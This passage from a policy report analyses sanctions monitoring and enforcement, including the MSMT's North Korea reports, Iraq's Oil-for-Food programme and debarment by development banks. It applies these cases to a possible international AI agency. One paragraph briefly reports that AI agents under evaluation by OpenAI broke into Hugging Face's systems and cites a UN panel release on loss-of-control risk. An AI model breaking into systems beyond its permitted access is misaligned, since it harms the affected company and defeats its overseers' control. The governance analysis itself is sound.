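The eleven states announced the team on 16 October 2024, less than six months after the panel closed. The states are the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The FCDO's *Joint statement on establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* (2024), from Britain's foreign ministry, describes the team's task as monitoring and reporting violations of the existing UN sanctions. The team cannot freeze an account or add a name to the UN list, though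 its member states can impose sanctions under their own laws.

A steering committee of the eleven governments first met in Washington on 19 February 2025, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team Steering Committee inaugural meeting joint statement* (2025). Neither statement explains who pays for the work, how many people do it or how the members vote, so outsiders cannot tell whether one member could keep a finding out of a report.

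The team gets most of its information from its members, and also uses open sources and material from companies and campaign groups. It has published three reports, each on a different subject.

### Arms for Russia

The MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia*, published on 29 May 2025, covers the subject that the UN panel was investigating when it closed. The MSMT reported that North Korea had sent Russia more than 20,000 containers of munitions since September 2023, at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024 and over 11,000 soldiers in late 2024.

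In return, Russia sent North Korea air defence equipment and oil. The MSMT cites an analysis by the BBC and the Open Source Centre, a research group, which counted 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a Russian oil terminal between March and October 2024 and estimated that they collected more than a million barrels. The UN allows North Korea 500,000 barrels a year. One MSMT member also said that Russia was letting North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank, which the Council listed in 2017, make payments through rouble accounts at a bank in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia.

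There is good evidence that North Korean missiles were used in Ukraine. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined wreckage there and identified North Korean parts. One missile had components marked "113", which may stand for 2024 in North Korea's calendar.

Many of the other claims rely on statements by an unnamed "MSMT participating state". One such state said that Russian ships had carried as many as 9 million rounds of ammunition in 2024, while the Open Source Centre estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million for a longer period, August 2023 to March 2025. The state counted more types of ammunition, which may explain some of the gap, but readers cannot ask an unnamed government how it reached its figure. UN panels protect their sources too, but this anonymous source is also one of the report's publishers.

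### Stolen cryptocurrency and hidden IT workers

The MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) estimates that North Korea stole at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025. About half came from a single theft in February 2025 from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The estimate includes only thefts that MSMT members could attribute to North Korea with high certainty, so the true total may be higher. In January 2026 the US State Department put the total for 2025 alone at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

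The thieves swap the stolen coins for other cryptocurrencies and mix them with other people's money to hide their origin. They usually end up with USDT, a dollar stablecoin, and sell it to brokers, mostly in China, for ordinary money. The MSMT found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from thefts or IT work.

North Korean IT workers take remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities. The MSMT estimates that they earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024. It also estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 of them were working abroad in early 2025 and another 450 to 1,200 inside North Korea. Each earned about $10,000 a month on average, by its estimate. At that rate, even the maximum of 3,200 workers would earn only $384 million a year, which is near the bottom of the income range. The team calls its headcount conservative, so there may be many more workers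 than it counted. If there aren't, the top of the income range is too high.

Several companies contributed directly to this report, including Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, and Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. Both helped the members attribute the thefts, so the figures have more support than the unnamed states could provide alone.

38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) called the MSMT report one of the most detailed accounts of North Korea's cyber operations, and called its evidence that some IT workers had taken part in thefts especially valuable. But the review also found that the report described many laundering methods without showing how they fit together or which brokers mattered most. A government with few analysts would struggle to turn such a report into a list of accounts to investigate.

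### Workers abroad

In 2017 the Council required states to send home North Koreans earning money on their territory by December 2019. The MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, published on 16 September 2026, estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans were still working in at least 17 countries.

The range is wide mainly because nobody outside China knows the number there. The team estimates 20,000 to 70,000 in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, leaving about 600 to 1,280 for all other countries. The upper total of 101,280 is less precise than it looks because almost all of it comes from the round figures for China and Russia.

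North Korean workers abroad earned $450 million to $800 million in 2025, and North Korea's government took 80 to 90 percent of their wages. This income should not be added to the IT workers' earnings, because the labour report also covers IT workers abroad. The North Korean workers in Russia earn about $7,500 a year on average. Some of them build military drones, and the Russian government has given workers student visas to disguise them as students.

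In March 2024 the UN panel estimated that more than 100,000 North Koreans were working in about 40 countries. The MSMT's figures may be lower because governments have sent workers home, or only because the two bodies counted differently.

The MSMT states that it cannot independently verify all the information in the media reports it cites. It still has high confidence in its findings because it evaluated this information and found it consistent with what the team already understood about the labour programme. This consistency is weak corroboration if the journalists got their information from officials of the MSMT's member governments. The UN panel on Libya handled unconfirmed footage better, reporting it separately and not counting it as proof of a violation.

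Before publication, the team notified 35 countries, including nearly all those identified in the report. It printed replies that contained new and substantive information. It also offered to publicise the efforts of governments that investigated the workers or sent them home, so a country named in one report could be credited for acting in the next.

### What governments did afterwards

The clearest result so far is a letter from Laos. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) describes the Laotian government's reply to an MSMT inquiry in July 2026. The government confirmed that 19 North Koreans named in the October 2025 report had entered the country in 2018 and 2019, said that all had left by 2025, and denied that several of the companies named in the report existed. It also said it had created a national committee to investigate the IT workers and apply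 the UN's rules. The report is very unlikely to have caused most of the departures, since it came out only in late October 2025.

Argentina opened an investigation into a woman accused of laundering IT workers' pay, and froze some assets. American officials, who had an interest in crediting the report, said Argentina was responding to it. Their claim is plausible because an annex to the report lists payment accounts used by a facilitator in Argentina. Pakistan opened a case against a person accused of forging identity documents for IT workers and began investigating two others.

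According to Greig, the labour report also says Vietnam has taken meaningful steps, but the only measure he describes there is a set of US sanctions. In March 2026 the United States sanctioned companies and people in Vietnam and Laos that the October report had named. It was also one of the governments that supplied information for that report, so it could have sanctioned them without the report.

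Other measures came before the MSMT report that describes them. In October and December 2024, three MSMT members raised concerns with Cambodia about Huione Pay, a payments company that North Korean hackers had used. Cambodia's central bank then declined to renew the company's licence, but it kept operating. On 15 October 2025, a week before the MSMT published its findings, the US Treasury cut off Huione Pay's parent group from the US financial system under section 311, the power it had used against Banco Delta Asia. The Treasury had published details of the hackers' use of Huione Pay that May, so the case was already public when the MSMT's report came out.

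China had also begun watching North Korean IT workers more closely by July 2025. Some MSMT members had given China names in 2024, but China had its own reasons to watch the workers, as its police had reportedly arrested one in April 2025 on suspicion of stealing Chinese military secrets.

In October 2026 the EU, Australia and the United States sanctioned people and organisations over North Korea's overseas workers, cyber activity and unlawful cooperation with Russia, according to *北朝鮮制裁で11か国とEUが共同声明 国連の監視役なき後のMSMT報告受け、米豪EUが指定* (春夏冬, 2026). The eleven states and the EU welcomed these sanctions in a joint statement on 28 October, six weeks after the labour report. Australia and the United States belong to the MSMT and had access to its information before the public did. The report may have mattered more in the EU, where all 27 governments must agree on new sanctions but only four belong to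 the MSMT. The other 23 could read the published evidence.

The MSMT's reports can easily get too much credit, as with a joint warning about North Korean IT workers that Japan, the United States, South Korea and other governments issued on 31 July 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026)). The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Joint statement on North Korean IT Workers* cites the MSMT's October report, but it also cites a similar warning that Japan, South Korea and the United States issued in August 2025, before the report existed.

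None of this has visibly reduced North Korea's income. The MSMT estimates that cryptocurrency theft supplied about a third of the country's foreign currency in 2024. The thefts and arms sales to Russia probably let North Korea earn more that year than it did before the Council tightened sanctions in 2016 and 2017. In late October 2026 a North Korean spokesperson said that Western governments could not prove their sanctions worked, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). The claim was self-serving, but the MSMT's own figures give it some support.

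### How the team compares with the UN panel

| | UN panel on North Korea | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Eight experts, by custom including one from each permanent member | Eleven governments, without China or Russia |
| Independence | Experts served in a personal capacity, under pressure from governments | Governments publish their own findings |
| Access to intelligence | What states chose to share with a panel that included Chinese and Russian experts | Members' own information, plus data from companies |
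| Speed | Normally two broad reports a year | Three reports in two years, each on one subject |
| Right of reply | Experts should normally offer one before publication | Advance notice to 35 countries for the 2026 report |
| Legal standing | The Council created it and told states to cooperate | No UN mandate, so states may ignore its questions |
| Exposure to a veto | A veto could end it at each renewal, and did | None, but members can leave or lose interest |

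The main advantage of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) is probably access to intelligence. A government that gave secret information to the UN panel had to assume that China and Russia would see it. The MSMT's members are mostly close allies. They still have to decide how much to publish, which is why so many findings are attributed to an unnamed state.

The MSMT can also publish quickly, because no UN committee handles its reports first. Its arms report appeared a month after the reporting period ended, while the public waited about two months for the Libya panel's 2026 report. But nearly eleven months passed between the MSMT's cyber and labour reports, and some subjects have had no report. In June 2026 a human rights group in Seoul found that North Korea's banned coal exports had rebounded since the Russian veto (Reuters, in DZRH News, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade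 rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). The loss of the panel may have contributed, but so may North Korea's closer ties with Russia. The old panel would normally have covered coal in its next report.

38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) predicted that neutral governments would tend to ignore the MSMT's questions, because answering meant extra work and might look like siding with the West. This was too pessimistic, since Laos answered and Argentina and Pakistan acted. But a state that ignores the team does not risk defying the Security Council, as it did when it ignored the UN panel. Some people may not notice this difference. Greig's article, for example, wrongly describes the MSMT as a UN body.

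The same analysis warned that members might go easy on China to protect their trade with it. The cyber report named Chinese banks, which suggests that members have not always gone easy on China, but nobody outside the team knows what they left out. The analysis also doubted that President Trump would support the team, given his friendly relations with North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. The United States was still taking part in October 2026. If it left, the other ten members could continue, but they would lose a major source of intelligence and the member whose sanctions banks fear most.

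For an AI agreement, a coalition like this would be a useful fallback if a powerful state blocked the official inspectors. Its members could pool satellite images, records of chip sales and information from companies, but they could not enter a data centre in a country that refused them. If either of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, stayed out of the coalition, its members would have to monitor that country entirely from outside. That country could also form its own coalition and publish rival findings.

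### The objection that the team has no mandate

In early 2026, North Korea called the team "illegal" and irrelevant to the United Nations (Daily Maverick, *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*). After the labour report, it called the team an American-backed "ghost group" and its scrutiny of North Korea's economic ties unlawful interference (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). 38 North expected Russia and China to argue that the team was illegitimate and served Western interests, because Russia had said much the same about the UN panel.

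North Korea is right that the team has no UN mandate, but this only means that the team cannot require anyone to cooperate and that its findings do not count as the UN's. Governments need no mandate to publish what they know, and the bans on North Korean workers and arms come from Council resolutions that China and Russia supported.

The charge that the team serves its members is more serious. On the UN panel, Chinese and Russian experts could challenge weak evidence before publication, which made the surviving findings more persuasive. Nobody in the MSMT has the same reason to challenge its evidence. The cyber report describes people in Japan and the United States who helped North Korean IT workers, and hackers' use of servers in the Netherlands. But exposing private helpers damages these governments much less than the Libya panel's findings of non-compliance damaged the United Kingdom and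 the United States.

The members answer that they are filling a gap Russia created. Japan's ambassador to the UN said the cyber report was meant to share information and encourage states to act, not to "name and shame" (Yamazaki, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki*). He offered to work with the Council and its North Korea committee, but the committee can add names to the UN sanctions list only if China and Russia agree.

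The eleven governments have also repeatedly asked the Council to restore the UN panel with its former strength and structure, most recently in the statement reposted as Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026). Restoring the panel would bring back its Chinese and Russian experts, so the request is hard to reconcile with the idea that the members set up the team to avoid being challenged. But they risk little by asking while Russia can veto the request.

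## When international bodies have held financial power of their own

To block someone's money, the Security Council usually has to order states to freeze it. In Iraq's case, the UN held the money itself. From December 1996 to 2003, foreign companies bought $64.2 billion of Iraqi oil and paid into a UN-controlled account at a New York bank. Iraq could spend its share only on goods the UN had approved.

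### How the UN came to hold Iraq's oil money

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the Security Council adopted resolution 661, which banned most trade and financial dealings with Iraq and created a sanctions committee, known as the 661 Committee. A US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in early 1991, but the Council kept the sanctions in place until Iraq disarmed. Ordinary Iraqis were soon short of food and medicine.

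In 1991 the Council twice offered to let Iraq sell oil if the proceeds went into a UN account and paid for relief. Iraq refused, saying the plan infringed its sovereignty. Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth (2005) concluded in *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* that Iraq's leaders also feared a relief programme would reduce the pressure on the Council to lift the sanctions altogether. Their report came from an inquiry appointed by the UN Secretary-General in 2004 and led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve.

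The UN therefore had a plan for an account but no oil money to put in it. In *Resolution 778 (1992)*, the Security Council tried to fill the account with Iraqi money held abroad. It ordered states to hand over what buyers had paid for Iraqi oil since the sanctions began. No state had to transfer more than $200 million or half of the total, and states could leave out money that others had a claim to. The UN was to repay the money with interest once Iraq exported oil under the plan.

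This went further than freezing the money, and China abstained. According to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting, China's representative said that seizing a country's frozen assets abroad affected that country's sovereignty and had complicated legal implications. The UN still could not take the money out of a foreign bank itself and depended on governments to transfer it.

Iraq gave way in 1996, after the Council had offered it better terms in resolution 986, adopted in April 1995. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a general and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected and revealed illegal weapons programmes, so the Council stopped considering an early end to the sanctions. After about fifty meetings, Iraq and the UN signed an agreement on 20 May 1996. It let Iraq choose who bought its oil and, except in the Kurdish north, who supplied the goods.

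### How the account worked

The Secretary-General chose the French bank Banque Nationale de Paris (BNP) to run the account from New York. It was an escrow account, which holds money that the bank may release only on agreed conditions. A sale of oil and a purchase of wheat, for example, would have worked like this:

1. An oil company agreed a purchase with Iraq's State Oil Marketing Organization. Independent oil experts at the UN checked that the contract used a price formula approved by the 661 Committee.
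2. The company's bank issued a letter of credit, which is a promise to pay once the seller produces the right documents. The payment had to go to the UN's account.
3. Inspectors from a Dutch company, Saybolt, watched the tanker load at one of two approved terminals, and the buyer paid.
4. A wheat supplier signed a contract with an Iraqi ministry. UN staff checked the price and paperwork, and the 661 Committee approved the contract if no member objected in time.
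5. Inspectors at one of four entry points confirmed that the wheat had arrived in Iraq, and BNP paid the supplier from the account.

The letter of credit for the wheat had to refer to the committee's approval and the confirmation of arrival, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, which ran the scheme. The Council also decided how the UN would divide the oil money.

| Use | Planned share of oil income |
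|---|---|
| Goods for central and southern Iraq | 53%, later 59% |
| Goods for the Kurdish north | 13% |
| Compensation for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait | 30%, later 25% |
| UN administration | 2.2% |
| Weapons inspections | 0.8% |

Iraq therefore paid for its own weapons inspectors. Their share of $64.2 billion would come to about $500 million. Unlike the budgets of sanctions panels, this money did not depend on UN members paying their dues on time.

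The Council at first let Iraq sell $2 billion of oil every 180 days, but removed the limit in December 1999. The inquiry found that the programme had maintained minimum standards of nutrition and health and had helped keep Iraq from obtaining weapons of mass destruction. The Congressional Research Service report *Iraq* says observers generally agreed that the programme had substantially eased Iraqis' suffering without ending it.

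### How Iraq got money outside the account

Iraq had the right to choose who bought its oil, and it favoured companies from Russia, France and China, permanent members of the Council that were more sympathetic to ending the sanctions. Russian companies bought almost a third of the oil.

From late 2000 Iraq also required buyers to pay an illegal surcharge, generally between 10 and 30 cents a barrel. They paid most of it into accounts in Jordan and Lebanon, and some in cash at Iraqi embassies. The embassy in Moscow took in more than $52 million.

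Iraq made far more from the companies that sold it goods. By late 2000 its ministries were demanding a kickback of about 10 percent on nearly every contract. A supplier that wanted $1 million for its trucks could charge $1.1 million, pay the extra $100,000 to Iraq, and recover it from the UN's own account. Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth (2005), in *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime*, found kickbacks on the contracts of 2,253 companies. Some may not have known, because an agent could have paid on their behalf.

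Smuggling brought in more than the surcharges and kickbacks combined. The inquiry estimated Iraq's illegal income during the programme as follows.

| Source | Estimated income |
|---|---|
| Oil trade with Jordan | $3.4 billion |
| Oil trade with Syria | $3.1 billion |
| Oil trade with Turkey | $0.8 billion |
| Other smuggling | $1.1 billion |
| Kickbacks on imported goods | $1.6 billion |
| Surcharges on oil | $0.2 billion |
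| Total | $10.2 billion |

About 82 percent of this money came from oil sales that never passed through the UN's account. A summary on ReliefWeb, a UN information service, puts smuggling at $10.99 billion, but that figure appears to include $2.6 billion from before the programme began.

UN inspectors checked only the programme's cargoes, so trucks carrying smuggled oil could drive past them. Governments knew about much of this trade. Jordan asked the 661 Committee for permission to import Iraqi oil, and the committee only "took note" of its plans. It put off a similar request from Turkey for years and then dropped it from the agenda. The United States tolerated both countries' trade. Syria reopened an oil pipeline from Iraq in November 2000, but Russia and France were reluctant to act against it, and the committee could not agree even to send Syria a letter about the pipeline. Syria joined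 the Council in 2002, which gave it a seat on the committee and the power to block any inquiry.

Controlling the account gave the UN no power over ports, roads or pipelines. Smuggling by sea fell over time as navies from the United States and other countries patrolled the Persian Gulf and Iran cooperated.

### What the committee and the bank could have stopped

The 661 Committee worked by consensus, which made it hard to respond to cheating. When its oil experts reported the surcharges, Russia said there was not enough evidence, and members agreed only to send buyers a warning. The committee did even less about kickbacks. In 2001 and 2002, UN staff sent it at least seventy reports that raised concerns about contract prices, but members apparently put only one of the contracts on hold for that reason.

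In October 2001 the United States and the United Kingdom began using the consensus rule to fight the surcharges, despite objections from China and Russia. They refused to approve the price of Iraq's oil until after the tankers had loaded, when they could see the oil's market value. Buyers could no longer count on a low price that left them enough profit to pay the surcharges. Iraq ended the surcharges in September 2002, but by then it was also selling less oil, which left less money for relief.

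The two governments succeeded because every sale needed their consent. Smuggling needed no consent from anyone at the UN, so the committee would have had to agree on new measures to act against it. An agency can therefore respond to cheating more easily if payments are withheld until its members approve them than if they continue until members agree to intervene.

BNP also had a chance to detect the surcharges. Besides running the account for the UN, BNP and its affiliates issued about three-quarters of the letters of credit that financed oil purchases. Many official buyers were little-known companies acting for large traders. Some traders asked BNP's Geneva office to keep their names out of the documents, and the office didn't tell the UN or BNP's New York office who was really paying.

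The bank replied that it had not broken its contract, that the UN had already vetted the buyers, and that Swiss secrecy law limited what it could share. Volcker and colleagues answered that the bank could have asked its clients to waive secrecy. They found no evidence that BNP knew its customers were paying surcharges through its accounts, but customers paid more than $10 million that way, and the bank apparently stopped none of the payments. BNP earned an estimated $173 million in fees from the programme, and it wanted to keep the oil traders as clients after the programme ended. The UN could have avoided this conflict of interest by barring its bank from financing the buyers.

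The inquiry also found that Benon Sevan, the UN official who ran the programme from New York, had secretly solicited and profited from Iraqi oil allocations. Sevan denied this. The inquiry faulted Secretary-General Kofi Annan for weak oversight and said the UN lacked the auditors and managers for such a large operation. National governments are vulnerable to corruption too, but an agency that controls billions of dollars is a more likely target for bribery than a panel of experts with a small budget.

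### Compensation from Iraqi oil

The UN Compensation Commission paid people, companies and governments for losses caused by the invasion of Kuwait. The Security Council created it in 1991, after declaring Iraq liable under international law. Its governing body had the same fifteen members as the Security Council and could take most decisions with nine votes and no veto, but decisions on securing Iraq's payments needed consensus. *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (Gaffey, 2022) accompanied the commission's final report to the Council.

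Claimants filed about 2.7 million claims, almost all through their governments. Nineteen panels of specialists, rather than a court, checked whether each loss had resulted directly from the invasion and how much it was worth. To save time, the commission paid fixed sums for the simplest claims, such as $2,500 for a person who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait. About 1.5 million claims succeeded. The commission awarded $52.4 billion of the $352.5 billion requested, according to UN Geneva's *Iraq makes final reparation payment to Kuwait for 1990 invasion* (2022).

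Most of the $52.4 billion came from Oil-for-Food and the arrangements that followed it, according to UN News' *Nearly $1 billion paid out by UN reparations panel for invasion of Kuwait*. Even 30 percent of the programme's oil sales would have been only about $19 billion, so Iraq must have paid most of the total after the programme ended in 2003.

By then the Council had lifted most of the sanctions and cut the commission's share of Iraq's oil income to 5 percent. Until 2011 the rest went into a fund for Iraq at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. After that Iraq controlled its oil income and made the payments itself. In December 2014 it asked to postpone them because it was fighting ISIL, and Kuwait supported the request. The commission granted one year and later added two more. Under a plan Iraq had proposed, payments resumed in 2018 at 0.5 percent of oil income and rose to 3 percent in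 2020.

Iraq made the last payment in January 2022, and the UN Compensation Commission (2022) then ended Iraq's duty to contribute. The later payments depended on Iraq's willingness to pay. It probably kept paying because it wanted to settle its dispute with Kuwait and regain its standing at the UN. The cost also fell on Iraqis who had no say in the invasion. Almost a third of the country's legal oil income was going to compensation while many of them depended on food rations. In 2000 the Council reduced that share to 25 percent to leave more money for relief.

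### Why the Iraq model was possible

Iraq had lost a war, and it could not export much oil by sea without permission from the foreign navies patrolling its coast. It still refused the UN's terms for five years while its people went hungry.

The Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq depended on a single product that is easy to see and measure. Oil leaves by pipeline or tanker, and the Security Council approved only two exit points, so inspectors could measure what each ship loaded and compare it with the payment. An AI developer earns its money over the internet from customers in many countries, so its income would be much harder to collect at one or two places.

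The permanent members also agreed on the basic arrangement, and all fifteen Council members voted for resolution 986. The United States and the United Kingdom wanted to preserve the sanctions, while France and Russia wanted Iraqi oil back on the market, and the programme gave each side part of what it wanted. Their disagreements soon weakened enforcement, but none of them used a veto to end the programme when it came up for renewal about every six months.

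Finally, banks and oil companies were willing to use the UN's account because their own governments had banned other payments to Iraq, and a company that paid elsewhere risked prosecution. Without those national laws, buyers could have paid Baghdad directly.

### Refusing contracts and aid

The World Bank has a narrower power that does not depend on defeating anyone. It lends governments money for projects such as roads and power stations, which the governments hire companies to build. If a company commits fraud or pays bribes to win this work, the bank can debar it, which means refusing to finance any contract with it.

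World Bank investigators present their evidence to a debarment officer and need only show that misconduct is more likely than not. The company can appeal to a separate sanctions board. Member governments do not vote on individual cases, so none has a veto. In 2019 the bank debarred China Railway Construction Corporation, a large Chinese state-owned company, for nine months over its conduct in bidding for a road project in Georgia. China could have blocked a comparable penalty in the Security Council.

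A company might not mind being banned by one lender, so the World Bank and four regional development banks agreed in 2010 to recognise each other's bans. If one bank publicly debars a company for more than a year, the others normally do the same, though each may opt out for legal or institutional reasons. China Railway's ban was too short for this rule to apply.

In the best-known case, the Canadian engineering company SNC-Lavalin accepted a ten-year ban in 2013 for one of its subsidiaries and more than a hundred affiliates, after the World Bank investigated suspected bribery over a bridge across the Padma river in Bangladesh. The bank had already cancelled a $1.2 billion loan for the bridge, which Bangladesh then built with its own money and opened in 2022. In 2017 a Canadian court acquitted three men of the alleged bribery after the judge excluded wiretap evidence, but the ban remained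 because the company had agreed to it in a settlement. The bank could withhold only its own loan and contracts, so it could not stop the bridge or imprison anyone.

The founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lets its board suspend technical aid to a country that breaks its safeguards commitments, which are meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons. This aid consists of equipment, training and advice for uses of nuclear technology such as treating cancer and generating electricity. The board has 35 member states, and none has a veto.

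Suspending aid has not changed the policy of a determined government. In June 1994 the board suspended all but medical aid to North Korea for obstructing inspections. North Korea left the agency three days later. In 2007, following a Security Council resolution, the board cut or froze 22 of Iran's 55 aid projects, but Iran went on enriching uranium. The aid was worth very little compared with a nuclear programme. The agency may also ask for its equipment back, but cannot remove it from a country that refuses.

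### Relying on states to block trade and collect fines

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) regulates trade in protected animals and plants. If a country persistently breaks its rules, a committee of member states can recommend that all other members stop trading with it in some or all of those species. The convention's staff have no ships or border posts, so the suspension works only if other countries' customs officers turn the goods away.

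A trade suspension can get a quick response from a country with legal exports to lose. In March 2023 CITES told its members to suspend commercial trade in listed species with Mexico, because Mexico had not produced an adequate plan to stop illegal fishing for totoaba, a large fish. Nets set for totoaba also drown the vaquita, a porpoise with about ten animals left. The suspension threatened legal exports such as reptile skins. Mexico submitted a better plan, and CITES lifted the suspension in less than three weeks. This shows that the suspension could produce a plan, but not that it reduced the illegal fishing. A country can also leave CITES, as the United Arab Emirates did in 1988 after CITES recommended a trade ban against it. It rejoined in 1990.

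The European Commission has the strongest of these powers. It can fine a company that breaks EU competition law up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, without a vote by member governments. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. The commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and Intel got the money back after winning in court in 2022.

If a company refuses to pay, the commission cannot seize its property itself. The EU's founding treaties make the commission's decision enforceable in every member state, but a national authority has to certify it, and local courts and bailiffs have to collect the money. Large companies usually pay before this is necessary, because they have offices, customers and bank accounts in Europe. The commission has much less power over a company that has none of these there.

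A foreign government can also try to protect its companies. When the commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising technology, President Trump threatened to retaliate against European trade. The threat did not cancel the fine, but it made the next one politically harder to impose.

Collecting money from a government is harder, unless the European Commission already owes it some. In 2024 the EU's highest court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for breaking EU asylum law. Hungary did not pay, so the commission began deducting the money from EU funds due to Hungary.

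### What an international body can reach

| Body | Money or benefit | Who held it | Who could refuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN in Iraq | Oil income | BNP in New York | Any committee member could block a contract | Smuggling bypassed the account |
| UN Compensation Commission | A share of oil income | A UN fund, once Iraq had paid | Iraq, in practice, after 2011 | Payments stopped when Iraq ran short |
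| Development banks | Contracts financed by their loans | The banks | Each bank can opt out of another's ban | Borrowers can find other money |
| IAEA | Technical aid | The agency | A majority of its board | The aid was worth too little |
| CITES | Legal trade in protected species | Traders and customs authorities | Any state that ignores the recommendation | Smugglers do not need permits |
| European Commission | Fines on companies | The company, until it pays | EU courts can annul a fine | National authorities must collect unpaid fines |

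An international body can withhold money it already holds or a benefit it grants, but it depends on states for anything else. The World Bank can immediately refuse to pay for a contract, while CITES depends on customs officers to act. Even the UN's account in New York received money only because governments had banned every other way to pay for Iraqi oil.

Controlling money or aid is also not enough if the target can do without it. North Korea gave up the IAEA's aid and Bangladesh gave up a World Bank loan. Iraq could not easily give up its oil income, but it still sold neighbours several billion dollars' worth of oil outside the UN's control.

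## What an international AI agency could build and what it would have to borrow

In December 2026, no international agreement limited how far companies or governments could develop AI, so an agency would have had nothing to enforce. The UN had bodies that studied and discussed AI, and the United States and China had agreed to talk about it.

The General Assembly set up the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts assess evidence but cannot inspect companies or penalise anyone. They released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026), days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting in Geneva for governments, companies, academics and campaigners (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026).

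In September the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The Security Council must find a threat to the peace before it imposes sanctions, so a government that wanted sanctions over AI could cite the release. Governments opposed to sanctions could also cite it, because the panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

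Two days later, executives from three leading AI companies briefed the Security Council, as Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluation and verification. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports calls for common standards and shared reporting of AI incidents.

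That same week the Chinese and American presidents met in Washington, and their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives China's account). According to the two official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). The channel could help officials find out whether an incident abroad was an accident, but it gives neither country a right to verify what the other tells it.

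The United States has no enforceable rules of this kind for its own companies either. On 29 September the leading developers signed a commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the commitment is only "morally binding" and that no public authority can receive reports or impose sanctions under it.

### What the proposals say about enforcement

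Recent research is mainly about detecting violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an AI agreement into its rules, the institution that penalises violations and the technical means of checking, and studies only the last. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) acknowledges that its methods detect violations and that someone else must investigate and act. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders could verify and audit limits on the development of advanced AI. Detection has to come first, since no government will punish a violation it doesn't know about, but even good detection methods don't settle who would freeze a violator's account.

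*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts proposals for international AI institutions into seven models, one of which is a body that enforces standards or restrictions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists the IAEA among the most common examples of that model and describes a 2025 proposal for the UN to convene an International Artificial Intelligence Agency by 2028. But the IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot enforce anything alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that an AI version would face the same limits.

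Several proposals leave enforcement to national authorities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an agency that would harmonise and monitor countries' own rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes letting a network of AI safety institutes pause a company's work if the risks were unacceptable. These institutes are national bodies, so a company would have to obey a pause order only if its own country's law required it to.

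In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries whose AI rules met its standards. Other countries would penalise uncertified ones by banning imports of products made with AI there, and could also stop selling them chips. Customs officers would enforce these restrictions, as they do when CITES suspends trade in a protected species.

### The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

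Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, including enforcement clauses, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until it can be made safe.

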